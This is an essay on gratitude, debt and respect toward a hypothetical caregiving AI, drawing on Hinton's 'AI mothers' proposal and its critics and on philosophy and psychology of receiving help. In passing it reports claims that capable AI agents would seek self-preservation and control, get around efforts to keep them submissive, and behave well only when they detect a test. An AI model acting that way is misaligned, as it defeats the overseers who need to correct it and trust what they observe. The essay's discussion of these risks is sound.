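# Depending on a far more capable AI: gratitude, respect and obligation

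## What relationship is being imagined

A caregiving AI is an AI system far more capable than the people who rely on it for things they need, such as medical treatment or managing their money. Nobody has built one in the full sense, but since 2025 several well-known AI researchers have argued in public about how people should live alongside machines more capable than they are. They have proposed relationships ranging from owner and tool to child and mother.

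People who receive long care from someone stronger often feel grateful. They can also feel permanently indebted, or the relationship can become one in which one side serves and the other gives orders. If the stronger party were a machine, the outcome would depend on facts about the machine and whoever runs it, which have come up only briefly in public debate.

### A mother instead of an assistant

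The best-known proposal comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 12 August 2025 he told an industry conference in Las Vegas that people need "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", as the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported in *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*.

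His reasons start with two subgoals he expects any capable AI agent to acquire quickly, staying in existence and getting more control (reported by Egan in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*). The usual argument for this is that both help with almost any other goal. He thinks companies that plan to keep such a system submissive will fail, because it will be much smarter than they are and will find ways around them. He compared its power over people to that of an adult who bribes a three-year-old with candy. So he looked for a case in which a more intelligent being yields to a less intelligent one, and found only a mother and her baby. A baby may not really control its mother, but the comparison gave him the design target of a system that cares about people and keeps caring after it has outgrown them.

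A system this clever might rewrite itself to remove the instinct to care, but Hinton argues that it would not want to. *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre que cuida de su bebé indefenso?* (Magdaleno, 2026) gives the fullest version of his argument, from a talk in Tenerife on 20 October 2026. Hinton said that a mother may long to sleep when her baby cries, but she would not choose to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer without it. The argument is reasonable for a system that already cares, but it does not explain how to build one, and Hinton admitted in 2025 that he did not know how to do that technically.

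He returned to the idea in 2026, on Canadian radio in February and then at a conference in Toronto, where he said that developers must make AI systems care more about people than about themselves. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* reports that he called this "the best I can do here, so far". He has backed a ban on developing superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human), and he offers maternal care as a plan in case it is developed anyway. He also thinks that only caring AI systems could protect people from rogue ones.

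One of Hinton's Toronto slides described the aim as letting humans be happy and realise "their full but rather limited potential". This differs from ordinary motherhood in a way that matters a good deal for gratitude. A human baby grows up and comes to understand what its mother did, and may thank her and look after her when she is old. The people in Hinton's picture understand from the start, at least in outline, what they are receiving, but they never become as capable as the AI.

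### The replies

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who heads the company World Labs, objected within a day. She told CNN that Hinton had framed the matter the wrong way and called for "human-centered AI that preserves human dignity and human agency". She added that no one should be asked, or should choose, to give up their dignity. The claim about choice is the stronger one, because it implies that a person who gladly accepted the role of the baby would still lose something she ought to keep, however good the care. But Li spoke of AI as a tool, while Hinton's worry concerns systems that have stopped behaving like one, so they are partly discussing different things. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI alignment company Softmax and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a third approach at the same conference, in which developers would build collaborative relationships between AI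 systems and people rather than instil human values in the systems.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the idea was a simplified version of his own. He wants engineers to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete objectives people give them, within built-in guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity* lists his examples, which range from empathy and subservience to humans to rules against swinging a robot arm near people while it holds a kitchen knife. LeCun regards these as the machine's equivalent of instincts. He notes that evolution gave many animals a drive to care for their young, and that as a side effect some of them also protect helpless creatures of other species, including ones they might otherwise eat.

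Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun agree that care must be built into AI, but they disagree about submission, although TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control* presented them as being in agreement. LeCun lists submission first, while Hinton's central argument is that it will not hold. LeCun imagines a servant with a kind disposition, while Hinton imagines something closer to a guardian. Hinton chose the word "mother" partly for that reason, and has said that you can fire an assistant but you can't fire your mother.

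That remark appears in a hostile column by Boran (2026), *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles held by privileged men*. Boran also reports an objection from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. On his view, a machine could at best simulate caring, which would not guarantee how it behaves once its incentives change. The biology is hard to dispute, but safety depends on whether a system reliably acts for people's good, and Thagard's point doesn't rule out some other mechanism that could produce that. The objection may matter more for gratitude, since people usually thank someone for caring and not only for the results.

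Other critics doubt that the instinct exists even in mothers. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity From Evil AI*, points to research which finds that many women don't bond immediately with a newborn and that the attachment often grows with time. This casts doubt on the word "instinct" and on the idea of a ready-made drive that engineers could copy. It is less clearly a problem for the proposal as a whole, because if people learn to care, then care can at least be acquired. Harrison Dupré also denies that people must choose between dominating AI and becoming its infants, a sharper version of Shear's point.

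### How much of this exists

Most of the imagined relationship does not exist yet. In his Tenerife talk of October 2026, Hinton said it was much more than possible that the next decade would bring systems able to do practically any intellectual task far better than people. So even one of the most worried people in the field places general superiority in the future. Some doubt that schedule. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute, has argued that computing infrastructure may reach physical limits first.

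People can already hand an AI system a long chain of decisions with little supervision, even though it does not exceed them at everything. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic said it had disrupted a large cyberattack in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's own coding system against about 30 organisations, without substantial human intervention in the attack itself (recounted in Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). The account is Anthropic's own and, by late 2026, a year old.

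People already rely on these systems for support as well as for work. Nuria Oliver, an engineer who directs the research foundation ELLIS Alicante, says in El Día's *Nuria Oliver, ingeniera* (August 2026) that people going through anxiety, depression, loneliness or an emotional crisis may come to credit a chatbot with authority or empathy it does not have. Its constant availability is part of the appeal. Oliver grants that a chatbot can give useful information or initial support, but she says it does not understand emotions and cannot replace a mental health professional's judgement. Some parents have sued chatbot companies. Oliver's account is an expert's impression, not a count of users, but it describes people treating a machine as a carer before any machine meets Hinton's description.

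The part that is still hypothetical is a system that surpasses people at nearly everything, is responsible for a person's whole life, and has a lasting concern for that person built into it. Nobody has a proven way to build in that concern, and checking for it would also be hard. Hinton warned in Tenerife that a system might detect a test and behave well during it, and he compared this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

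### Ruth and her system

Ruth is an imaginary 68-year-old woman with a heart condition and a kidney disease whose treatments interfere with each other. An AI system sets her doses each morning from her blood results. It also invests her pension, pays her bills and runs the house, including ordering food that her kidneys can cope with. Her doctors stopped checking its decisions some years ago because they could no longer follow the reasons for them. No person or team could take over without Ruth becoming seriously ill.

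Ruth is in the position Hinton described at Starmus, the science festival in Tenerife, when he said that people may one day understand an AI's reasoning no better than rats understand prime numbers. He added, as elDiarioAR reported in *Geoffrey Hinton*, that if a far superior AI tells you something is true, you had better believe it. Ruth believes what the AI tells her, since she has little choice and it has been right so far.

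Ruth's care could stay exactly this good while other facts about her situation changed, such as whether the system has experiences. It might adjust her doses without feeling anything, as a thermostat adjusts the heating, though with far more skill. Or it might find her calls at three in the morning a burden and her recovery a pleasure. Ruth could not tell which by watching her doses change. Hinton thinks some existing systems may already have subjective experiences. In a *Nature* commentary of October 2026, the researchers Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi argued that current systems are not conscious and that intelligence alone is not sufficient evidence of experience. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) presents both positions and makes a fair objection to Hinton's. He relied on evidence that AI systems behave differently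 when they recognise a test, which a system could do without feeling anything.

The relationship also depends on whether Ruth could leave. No human could replace the system, but another system might. In one version, three companies offer care of equal quality, and Ruth can move her records between them in an afternoon. In another, only one system can treat her, and leaving it means accepting an early death. Hinton comes close to deliberately choosing the second version in his remark about firing your mother.

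Control of the system can also vary. The provider is the company or body that builds the system, runs it and can change it. Ruth's provider might be a public health service, or a firm that could suddenly raise the price or alter the system's character. She might control the system herself, or nobody might, which is where Hinton's argument tends to lead. The image of mother and baby leaves out the provider, since nobody owns a mother or can modify her. Boran also focuses on the providers, arguing that the real divide is between the few companies that build AI and everyone else. Hinton told Fortune that short-term profits drive the research for the companies' owners. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports that he also wants an independent authority to approve AI models before release, as the American FDA does for drugs, so he does not rely entirely on the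 machine's good will.

These features can combine awkwardly. A system with experiences might belong to a company that can delete it, in which case neither Ruth nor the system can leave the arrangement.

### Thanks, debts and duties

Suppose that the system catches a dangerous drug interaction one night and Ruth wakes up well. She may simply feel appreciation, as a farmer is glad of rain, which doesn't require a benefactor. Gratitude is felt towards someone for meaning to do her good. She recognises what they did, wishes them well and is ready to act on that goodwill. Philosophers disagree about what conditions the system would have to meet to be such a benefactor. Indebtedness is the often uncomfortable sense of having to give something in return, and Ruth might feel it without much goodwill, for instance if she started to dread asking for anything more.

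Reciprocity means that each party responds to the good the other does for it, whether or not the response is equal. Sending a thank-you note after a loan is a small example, and so is lending the other person money later.

Respect covers two attitudes, and because of the gap in ability, the system could have one for Ruth without the other. Recognition respect means giving someone's standing due weight when deciding how to act. The system would show it by accepting Ruth's refusal of a treatment it recommends. Appraisal respect is esteem for merit or achievement. Ruth could easily have that for the system's medical skill, but it is harder to see what the system would esteem in hers. Hinton raised the underlying worry in Tenerife when he observed that people think they are cleverer than chickens and so give them no rights. On a panel at the same festival, he also questioned whether intelligence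 should decide who deserves more rights, now that humans may stop being the most intelligent.

Dependence means needing what another party provides and having no good alternative source. Ruth depends on her system in the version of the story with only one provider. In the version where she can switch providers in an afternoon, she still depends on AI care in general, but much less on any one provider.

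In this debate, the word "obligation" tends to blur the duty Ruth feels to give something back for what she has received with the system's duty to serve her. Either can exist without the other. Ruth may feel she owes a great deal to a system that was bound to help her, as patients often feel towards a salaried nurse. Or she may feel that, because she pays a monthly fee, she owes nothing to a system that has a duty to treat her.

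The duty to serve must also belong to someone. If the system has no experiences and makes no choices of its own, the duty most plausibly belongs to the provider, which has promised Ruth her care and uses the system to keep that promise. It is strange to say that LeCun's hardwired machine has a duty, because it could only pursue the objectives people gave it and so could not fail in that duty. If the system does have experiences, Hinton's wish that it should care more about people than about itself begins to look like a demand for lifelong self-sacrifice, made before the system exists. Ruth's comfort would then depend on another being's lifelong sacrifice, and her gratitude, however sincere, might not be an adequate response.

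What sort of relationship Ruth has depends on the answers to four questions. Does she owe anything for a benefit so large that she could never match it? Is there anyone in or behind the system whom she can thank, or only a result to be glad of? If there is someone, does she have anything to give that they could want or use? And could she and the system respect each other when it understands her body and her money far better than she does, and it or its provider could stop looking after her at any time?

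## Whether a benefit that cannot be repaid leaves a debt

Assume for now that someone in or behind Ruth's system does mean her well, so that she has a benefactor to be grateful to. It is easy to argue that her care then leaves her in debt for life:

1. Gratitude requires Ruth to give back as much as she has received.
2. She can never give that much back to a carer so much more capable than she is.
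3. So she stays under an obligation to it for good.

English speakers have used the phrase "debt of gratitude" for centuries, and philosophers have harshly condemned people who fail to honour one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude* cites some of these judgments, including Hume's view that ingratitude is the most horrid crime a human being can commit.

However, the argument depends on an unstated premise, that an obligation can outlast any possibility of meeting it. Courts often cancel money debts when a debtor goes bankrupt, and many philosophers hold that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. On that view, Ruth's inability to repay would release her. A poor debtor may still owe the money, since she ought to pay if she ever comes into some, but Ruth is never going to catch up with the system. So the argument works only if gratitude is an unusual kind of obligation,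 as Immanuel Kant thought it was.

### Kant and the giver who went first

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant called gratitude a sacred duty. He meant, among other things, that no grateful act can completely discharge it, so a person who owes gratitude always will. Mumbrú Mora (2025), in *The Systematic Significance Of Gratitude In Kant’s Practical Philosophy*, finds the reason in student notes on Kant's lectures. Kant said that even if he returned fifty times what a benefactor had given him, they would still not be even, because the benefactor had helped him first and without owing it, while he would only be repaying.

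Kant agrees with the argument from debt that an obligation can be permanent, but he doesn't share its premise about equal returns. On his account, the obligation remains even after an equal or much larger return, so whether it lasts doesn't depend on the size of the benefit or the abilities of the two parties. A woman whose neighbour once fed her cat is under a permanent obligation in exactly the sense that Ruth is. Few people would find that frightening, so the permanence Kant described is probably not what worries people about depending on an AI.

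The neighbours can take turns, though. Next year the woman may be the first to help, perhaps by driving her neighbour to hospital, and then each has a lasting reason to be grateful to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a clearer case, in which someone helps a stranger and later learns that the stranger once helped him. He wasn't trying to repay anything, so he has matched the original kindness in the way Kant thought nobody could. Ruth would find this much harder, because her system deals with most problems before she notices them and may have few needs that she could meet. Kant's argument still supports a smaller worry in her case, that she will never be the first to help.

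Kant advised people not to accept benefits they could do without. He condemned ingratitude, which he thought came largely from a fear of taking "the inferior position of a dependent in relation to his protector". According to the encyclopedia, by the time of the *Metaphysics of Morals* he held that shame at being helped is natural but rests on a mistake about where a person's moral worth comes from.

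He also thought that someone who helps a poor person has a duty to act as if the help were owed, or only a slight favour, to spare that person humiliation. For Ruth's system, that might mean adjusting her doses without telling her each morning how close she had come to dying. The rule is awkward to follow honestly, because Ruth may well want to know.

### Gratitude without an equal return

An equal return can be a failure of gratitude, which counts against the argument's first premise. If a dinner guest left the price of the meal on the table, most people would take it as an insult. Some philosophers advise against returning a favour too soon, in too similar a form or at too close a value, because the giver may see it as payment and so as a refusal of the gift.

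The Roman philosopher Seneca had attacked the same premise in the first century. In *On Benefits*, he argued that much of a gift's worth lies in the giver's willingness, which is why someone who gives late or insultingly can expect little thanks. A person who receives a gift gladly has therefore already returned the most important part of it, the goodwill. In the fifth book, Seneca imagines a recipient telling a richer friend, "You are able to give much; I can do nothing but receive." He thinks the two are still equals in spirit, much as lightly armed soldiers can be as brave as the heavily armed force facing them. He adds that if it were a disgrace to receive more than one gives, nobody should accept anything from princes and kings. Seneca had a personal interest in the answer, because he had received much of his fortune from the emperor Nero.

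Seneca thought that a recipient who welcomes a benefit warmly has answered the goodwill behind it, but should still look for a chance to give something similar in return for the thing itself. He is ungrateful if he ignores such a chance, but he has done nothing wrong if one never comes. On this view, Ruth would owe the system a readiness to help, which she can fully have even if it never needs her help.

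One might object that this standard is too easy to meet, since anybody can claim to be ready. The American philosopher Fred Berger answered in his 1975 essay *Gratitude* that grateful people show they value the giver as a person, and not only what the giver supplies. After a very great kindness, words won't show this, and the recipient must do something that takes obvious sacrifice. The size of the sacrifice matters, even if the return is worth very little to the giver. A pensioner who spends a month knitting a blanket for the surgeon who saved her has done enough, although the surgeon could easily buy a better one.

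Gratitude must involve more than display, however. The philosopher A. D. M. Walker pointed out that a grateful person would also want to help a benefactor secretly. So gratitude must include some concern for how the benefactor's life goes. Ruth could have that concern for the system too, if it is the kind of thing whose life can go well or badly.

In her 1988 paper *Gratitude and Obligation*, Claudia Card objected to the word "debt". She argued that a kindness that created a real debt would be a loan, with no kindness to be grateful for. She suggested thinking of the recipient as a trustee. A benefactor shows confidence in you, roughly as a depositor does by leaving something in your keeping, and you can be proud of that confidence instead of ashamed at owing. Card took the duty that goes with it from Thomas Hobbes. She later restated this basic obligation in *Gratitude to the Decent Rescuer*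 as giving one's benefactor no good cause to regret having befriended one. Access to Insight's *The Lessons of Gratitude* presents a similar idea from Buddhist teaching. People can make a real sacrifice for someone only if they trust that person to make good use of it, and the recipient has to repay that trust.

Ruth can meet an obligation like this without being clever or rich, by not wasting what she gets and not turning on whoever gave it. But even a willing trustee may not want many deposits at once, and Card allowed that a benefactor sometimes needs to ask permission before doing a favour. Ruth receives a new favour every morning and never considers them one by one. Also, if she must live so that her carer never regrets helping her, the carer's standards start to govern her life. It might, for example, object to her smoking as a waste of its work. Ruth would need some say in what counts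 as "good cause" for regret.

In *Gratitude, Self-Interest, and Love*, Berkovski (2014) raises a more radical objection, rejecting the idea of a fitting return altogether. He argues that goodwill in the sense of love requires no reward, so the idea of a proportionate response to it makes no sense. If he is right, people would be especially unlikely to owe a return to a motherly AI of the kind Hinton wants. He concludes that gratitude has no place even in relationships where people trade favours, but this follows only if gratitude is a kind of reward, which Berger and Card deny.

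The premise that Ruth can never give enough back depends on how one measures "enough". If the measure is what the care is worth to her, she can never repay it. But some philosophers think people owe gratitude only to a benefactor who gave something up or took a risk, and Kant also thought that how much gratitude is due depends partly on the giver's sacrifice. A system that sets a dose in a fraction of a second may have given up almost nothing, and Ruth's monthly fee might more than make up for it. The usual objection is that an all-powerful god would give up nothing either, and believers still think they should thank him. Aristotle measured some returns by what the person repaying is able to give, and by that standard Ruth would owe even less.

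### Hobbes on equals and superiors

Hobbes was more interested in how recipients come to feel than in what they owe. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), he claims that a man who receives more from an equal than he can hope to repay will pretend to love the giver and secretly hate him. Like a desperate debtor, he avoids the giver and silently wishes him somewhere he will never have to see him again. Hobbes reasons that "benefits oblige, and obligation is thraldom" (bondage), so an obligation that can never be repaid is perpetual bondage, which is hateful when it is to an equal.

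But if the receiver hopes to repay it, even a gift from an equal or an inferior inclines him to love the giver, because he expects the help to go both ways. The two may then compete over who can do more for the other, which Hobbes calls the noblest and most profitable contest possible. The loser gets a kind of revenge by admitting he has lost.

Hobbes thinks benefits from an acknowledged superior also incline the receiver to love the giver, with or without hope of repayment. The receiver already stands lower, so the obligation does not lower him further. And by accepting cheerfully, he honours the giver so much that people generally count it as repayment.

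Hobbes's passage seems encouraging for people who would have to live with far more capable machines, but only if they give up any claim to equality before the gift arrives. Ruth never thought she was her system's equal at medicine, so she should escape the hatred, and her thanks would repay the benefit. This form of repayment is also suspect, because it confirms that the receiver is inferior. In the previous chapter, Hobbes explains honour as a sign of the value we set on another person, and he measures that value by the person's power. A servant who is fond of a good master fits this description, and Fei-Fei Li objected to Hinton that nobody should be asked to accept a position like that.

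Whether Ruth has to make this sacrifice depends on what kind of superiority she admits. Patients know that surgeons understand their bodies better than they do, but they don't conclude that surgeons outrank them, and on the whole they don't hate them. Hobbes does not separate skill from rank in this passage. He had little reason to, because he thought people were by nature roughly equal in body and mind, so the superiors he knew were mostly people with more power or a higher title. A caregiving AI would be superior mainly in ability, and Ruth could admit that while still insisting on her right to refuse its treatments. Hobbes gives no reason to think that this milder admission would be enough to prevent resentment. The example of surgeons is hopeful, but their patients go home after surgery, while Ruth remains in the AI's care.

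Some of the hatred in Hobbes's first case comes from pride, which may not be worth keeping. Aristotle described a great-souled man who is glad to do good but ashamed to receive it, because giving belongs to the superior person and receiving to the inferior. Lear (2024), in the Amherst Lecture in Philosophy, calls this a relic of an aristocratic outlook and argues that gratitude is one of the ways people flourish. Lear is discussing relations between human beings. If the point carries over, Ruth need not be ashamed of depending on a carer, though she could still object to the terms.

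### Grown children

Children receive years of help from people far more capable than they are, and they can't repay it. If help on that scale left a debt, almost everyone would be in debt to whoever brought them up.

The American philosopher Jane English argued in *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?* (1979) that only favours between people who are not friends create debts. If a man asks a neighbour to take in his mail while he is on holiday, he owes her the same service when she travels, and then they are even. Parents mostly make their sacrifices unasked and out of love, which in her view creates no debt. She held that grown children's duties to their parents come from the friendship between them, and depend on what the parents need and what the children can manage, not on how much the parents once spent.

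The debt view does have strange results. A daughter who was ill throughout her childhood would owe her parents far more than her healthy sister does, though neither chose her health. Similarly, Ruth would owe more than a healthy neighbour who uses the same system, because her kidneys are bad.

On English's own view, the duties lapse if the friendship dies, which many people dislike. Simon Keller pressed this kind of objection in *Four Theories of Filial Duty* (2006), arguing that people can let a friendship fade when their interests change but can't treat their parents that way. He also rejected the debt theory, partly because a debtor can pay up and be finished, and the theory that filial duty is simply gratitude, because gratitude doesn't usually demand so much for so long. He argued instead that children have duties because only they can provide certain "special goods", which a parent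 can get only from her child, or a child only from his parent. For example, a nurse can give an old man his medicine, but only his daughter can give him a place in her life.

Both accounts release Ruth from debt, but neither gives her an easy substitute. English's depends on something like a friendship between Ruth and the system. Keller's depends on Ruth being able to give the system something it could get from nobody else, and it is hard to say what that would be for a system that looks after millions of people.

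Parents also made the child whose needs they meet, which seems to weaken their claim to a return. A provider could be in a similar position if it encouraged Ruth's doctors to stop checking the system's decisions, because it would have helped to create the need it now meets. Kant had a related doubt about rich donors. He thought that their ability to give came mostly from unjust government, which had made other people poor enough to need them, and he asked whether such help deserves to be called beneficence. Card shared this worry, since someone can feel deeply grateful for a thing that she had a right to all along. Card called this misplaced gratitude, and *Misplaced Gratitude and the Ethics of Oppression* traces the idea to her concern with what oppression does to people.

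### Organ recipients

The best evidence that a benefit that cannot be repaid can burden people comes from transplant medicine. The sociologist Renée Fox and the historian of medicine Judith Swazey spent years observing American transplant units and talking to patients, families and staff. In *Spare Parts* (1992), they described what they called the tyranny of the gift. A recipient cannot give back anything physically or symbolically equivalent to a donated heart or kidney. Fox and Swazey found that recipients, donors and their families could become bound to one another as creditors and debtors, which sometimes made all of them miserable.

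Some transplant recipients felt that they owed something in return, although nobody had asked for it. Relatives of a dead donor might also feel that he lived on in the recipient and want a part in that person's life, and a living donor might take a close interest in what a brother or sister was doing with the kidney. Transplant teams were at first fairly open about who had given what to whom, but they later came to favour anonymity when the donor was dead, largely because of these entanglements.

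This fieldwork does not establish how common such suffering is or how much of it comes from the debt rather than the illness. It does show that the feeling can arise even when the giver gave freely and without conditions, so a caregiving AI's good intentions would not be enough to prevent it. Experiments that separate gratitude from indebtedness support this conclusion. A hospital can keep a donor's name from a patient, but that remedy won't work for Ruth, who deals with her benefactor every day.

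Some philosophers and patients respond to a benefit they cannot return by giving to someone else. Kant held that if a benefactor has died, the recipient should pass the kindness on, and some transplant patients campaign for organ donation or help others who are waiting. First Things' *Labor of gratitude* quotes a passage that treats passing the gift on as the natural end of gratitude. In that passage, the recipient labours until she has become similar to the gift or its giver and can give the gift away again, and her urgent sense of debt then fades. Ruth will never come close to her system in ability, but she might become a more attentive neighbour because of it.

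### A debt that people want to keep

The Filipino notion of *utang na loob* presents lasting debt more favorably than the views discussed so far. *Utang* means debt and *loob* means a person's inner self. The phrase usually refers to what one owes someone for help at a time of real need, or for one's upbringing. Filipinos often say that one can never fully repay such a debt, especially to one's parents. Calling someone *walang utang na loob*, a person without it, is a serious insult.

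The sociologist Mary Hollnsteiner described the Filipino concept of *utang na loob* in 1961 as a form of reciprocity, and outsiders have often read it as a rather heavy system of obligations. Virgilio Enriquez, who founded a movement to build a psychology on Filipino concepts, objected to the translation "debt" and argued that the idea is closer to gratitude and solidarity. On his reading, people don't try to repay a kindness exactly, because that would suggest they wanted nothing more to do with the other person. When someone returns a kindness, perhaps with a little extra, the other person has a reason to do something in turn, and the two families may go on like this for generations.

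This is a good answer to the assumption that a permanent obligation must be bad. It also fits Mumbrú Mora's reading of Kant, in which paying a creditor ends the relationship, while gratitude creates a moral tie that nobody needs to discharge.

But many Filipinos have criticised *utang na loob* for how it can go wrong. Politicians have secured votes with favours, such as paying a hospital bill or giving a nephew a job. Poor tenants have felt bound to landlords whom they could repay only with service and loyalty. The bond works best among people who take turns needing each other. It turns into patronage when one side always gives, and Ruth's arrangement is closer to the tenants' than to one of mutual help.

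### When a gift turns into a loan

A lender is entitled to repayment, but philosophers generally agree that a benefactor is not. *What Kind of a Debt is a Debt of Gratitude?* treats as the central puzzle how a recipient can owe gratitude to a particular person who can't insist on it. Some philosophers conclude that there is no real obligation. Others, such as Tony Manela, allow a benefactor to reproach an ungrateful recipient in bad cases, but not to demand anything.

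The philosopher Roslyn Weiss argued that people who help in order to gain the standing to demand something later are lending. Mixed motives don't turn a gift into a loan, and neither does hoping for a thank-you letter. A company that openly charges Ruth for care is selling it, and once she has paid the agreed fee, she owes it no more money. She might still be grateful to someone who did more than the contract required.

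Gratitude can also stop being due after the help has been given. Suppose the provider treats Ruth for free for ten years, then sends her a bill, or asks for the right to sell her medical records because of all it has done for her. On Weiss's account, the demand makes the earlier help look like a loan, and the gratitude the provider is relying on may no longer be due. Berger thought the same about a benefactor who uses a past kindness to guilt the recipient into complying.

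Using a gift as leverage can be hard to recognise, because gratitude does give people reasons to say yes. If an old benefactor is in trouble and asks for a reasonable favour, a grateful person helps, and Manela thinks that person has little latitude to refuse. A company could imitate that request by telling its patients that a new law threatens the service and asking them to write to their representatives. The request could be honest and made without any intended threat, but Ruth can't judge it freely if the same company sets her doses and she has nowhere else to go.

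The state is a similar case, and some philosophers have argued that citizens must obey it out of gratitude for its benefits. In their view, gratitude forbids harming a benefactor, and breaking the law harms the state. Critics reply that people pay for these benefits through taxes, that the state may not have their good as its main aim, and that secretly breaking a law need not harm it. Terrance McConnell kept a weaker version, in which people whom the state has treated fairly owe it some things, such as voting or a period of voluntary service, but perhaps not obedience. The objections apply at least as well to a company that runs a caregiving AI, since it charges fees and may be run mainly for profit. Ruth could be sincerely grateful for ten years of good care and still refuse a treatment, or vote for a government that promised to break the company up.

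## How people respond to being helped by other people

What Ruth would feel is a separate question from what she owes, as the transplant patients' experience suggests. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people feel when they are helped, often by arranging for one stranger to do another a small favour or by asking people to imagine one. Ruth's care is much larger and never stops, so their results apply to her only loosely. Research with disabled people is closer to her situation, but it relies more on interviews, which are worse than experiments at separating causes from effects.

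### When the giver expects something back

In 2006 the psychologist Philip Watkins and three colleagues published two studies in which people read short imaginary scenes about receiving a gift. The researchers varied how strongly the giver signalled that he expected something in return, and measured gratitude and indebtedness separately. As the expectation grew, people reported more indebtedness and less gratitude. They also said they would be less likely to help that giver in future.

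So hinting that a favour should be returned may make the recipient less likely to return it. If Ruth's provider wrote to her every January listing the emergencies it had got her through, she might feel more indebted to it and less inclined to do anything for it. Watkins and his colleagues concluded that a debt of gratitude comes from within the recipient and is not like an economic debt. Their conclusion is close to Roslyn Weiss's distinction between a gift and a loan.

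People in these studies only said how they would feel. Another objection is that gratitude and indebtedness are not so easily separated. *The meaning and valence of gratitude in positive psychology* cites older research in which the two rose and fell together, and adds that a person can be both grateful for a present and embarrassed by it. Both findings could be right, because a large favour probably produces more of each feeling than a small one, while a hint about repayment makes them diverge. Ruth's benefit is enormous, so she could easily feel a lot of both even if nobody hinted at repayment.

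The evidence that gratitude makes people reciprocate is weaker than it once seemed. In a well-known 2006 experiment, Monica Bartlett and David DeSteno had a stranger rescue some participants from an apparent computer failure and later ask for help with a tedious task. The participants who had been rescued helped more, and their gratitude seemed to explain why. *Gratitude, indebtedness, and reciprocity* describes a failed attempt to replicate this result with a measure of indebtedness added. Receiving help did not make people more likely to reciprocate, and neither gratitude nor indebtedness was associated with reciprocating. One failed replication doesn't overturn the original result, but it is a reason not to assume that people who report feeling grateful will act on it.

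Some people already feel grateful to a benefactor who needs nothing and whom they can't repay. Leonhardt, Stellar and colleagues (2025) studied gratitude to God in *It's Hard to Shake God's Hand*, using a survey, daily diaries and a further study. They expected believers to think less about repaying God, who is all-powerful and gains nothing from it, and more about doing good to others. They report that gratitude to God motivates people to pass kindness on. Ruth might respond in the same way, although she would have no tradition to guide how she acts on her gratitude, as believers usually do.

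### Help that threatens self-esteem

A giver who wants nothing back can still make someone feel small. In the early 1980s, Jeffrey Fisher, Arie Nadler and Sheryle Whitcher-Alagna compared several explanations for why people sometimes dislike being helped. People may be uncomfortable getting more than they give, resent losing some freedom, or suspect the helper's motives. The three psychologists proposed that much of this dislike depends on what the help implies about the recipient.

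Nearly all help can both support and threaten the person who receives it. It can show that someone cares, and it usually solves a problem. But it can also suggest that the recipient could not manage alone, which produces self-threat, the feeling that an event casts doubt on one's competence or worth. In one model, the reaction depends on whether the support or the threat is stronger. When the support is stronger, people feel better about themselves and the helper, and are content to keep receiving help. When the threat is stronger, they feel worse, like the helper less and may turn down the next offer, but they also try harder to cope by themselves. The help people enjoy most may therefore do the least to make them self-reliant.

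In *Effect of donor resources on recipient self-esteem and self-help*, a study from the 1970s, Fisher and Nadler varied whether participants received aid and whether the potential donor had many resources or few. When the donor had many, people who received aid saw themselves less positively than people who received none, and they tended to do more to help themselves afterwards. Aid from a donor with few resources had the reverse effects. Another of their experiments, *The Effect of Similarity Between Donor and Recipient on Recipient's Reactions*, found that aid from a similar person lowered people's self-esteem for the moment, while aid from a dissimilar person raised it.

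The similarity result fits Hobbes's claim that a benefit from an equal is the hardest to bear. The result about resources fits it less well, since a donor with plenty is more like a superior than an equal. Similarity does not always make help harder to accept. In a 1996 experiment by Schneider and colleagues, Black Americans who received unsolicited help from a white person had lower self-esteem than those who received it from another Black person. Help from someone of another race may suggest something about the recipient's whole group, which matters more than whether two strangers have similar tastes.

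These findings lead to conflicting predictions about Ruth. Her system has far greater resources than she does, which should make its help more threatening, but it is also very unlike her, which should make its help less threatening. She probably never compared herself with anything that can balance two sets of drugs every morning. Paying the bills is different because she used to do that herself. Nadler later suggested that help hurts less when it concerns something people don't much care about, such as getting a car out of the mud. If Ruth had spent her career as a bookkeeper, she might mind losing her accounts more than losing control of her doses.

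In a 1974 experiment, Broll and colleagues found that people liked a helper less when they had needed to ask for help than when the helper had offered it. The researchers thought that asking felt like admitting a lack of ability. Other psychologists have argued the opposite, that people prefer help that answers their own wishes. Ruth's system spares her from asking, but only by deciding for itself what she needs.

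### Solving the problem or teaching someone to solve it

Nadler (2002), in *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations*, distinguishes dependency-oriented help, which provides the full solution, from autonomy-oriented help, which gives people the tools to find it themselves. A tutor gives dependency-oriented help by writing a student's essay and autonomy-oriented help by showing her how to plan it. Providing the full solution implies that the student has nothing to contribute, and she will need the tutor again for her next essay.

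His main subject is help between groups of unequal status. He argues that a high-status group may prefer to give full solutions because these keep the other group dependent, especially if it feels its position is under threat. He also allows for real altruism. He expects the low-status group's response to depend on whether its members think the inequality is legitimate and likely to last. If they do, they will accept full solutions fairly willingly. If they don't, they will tend to refuse such help, because taking it would amount to admitting inferiority, or they will accept only tools or help within a relationship in which each group helps the other.

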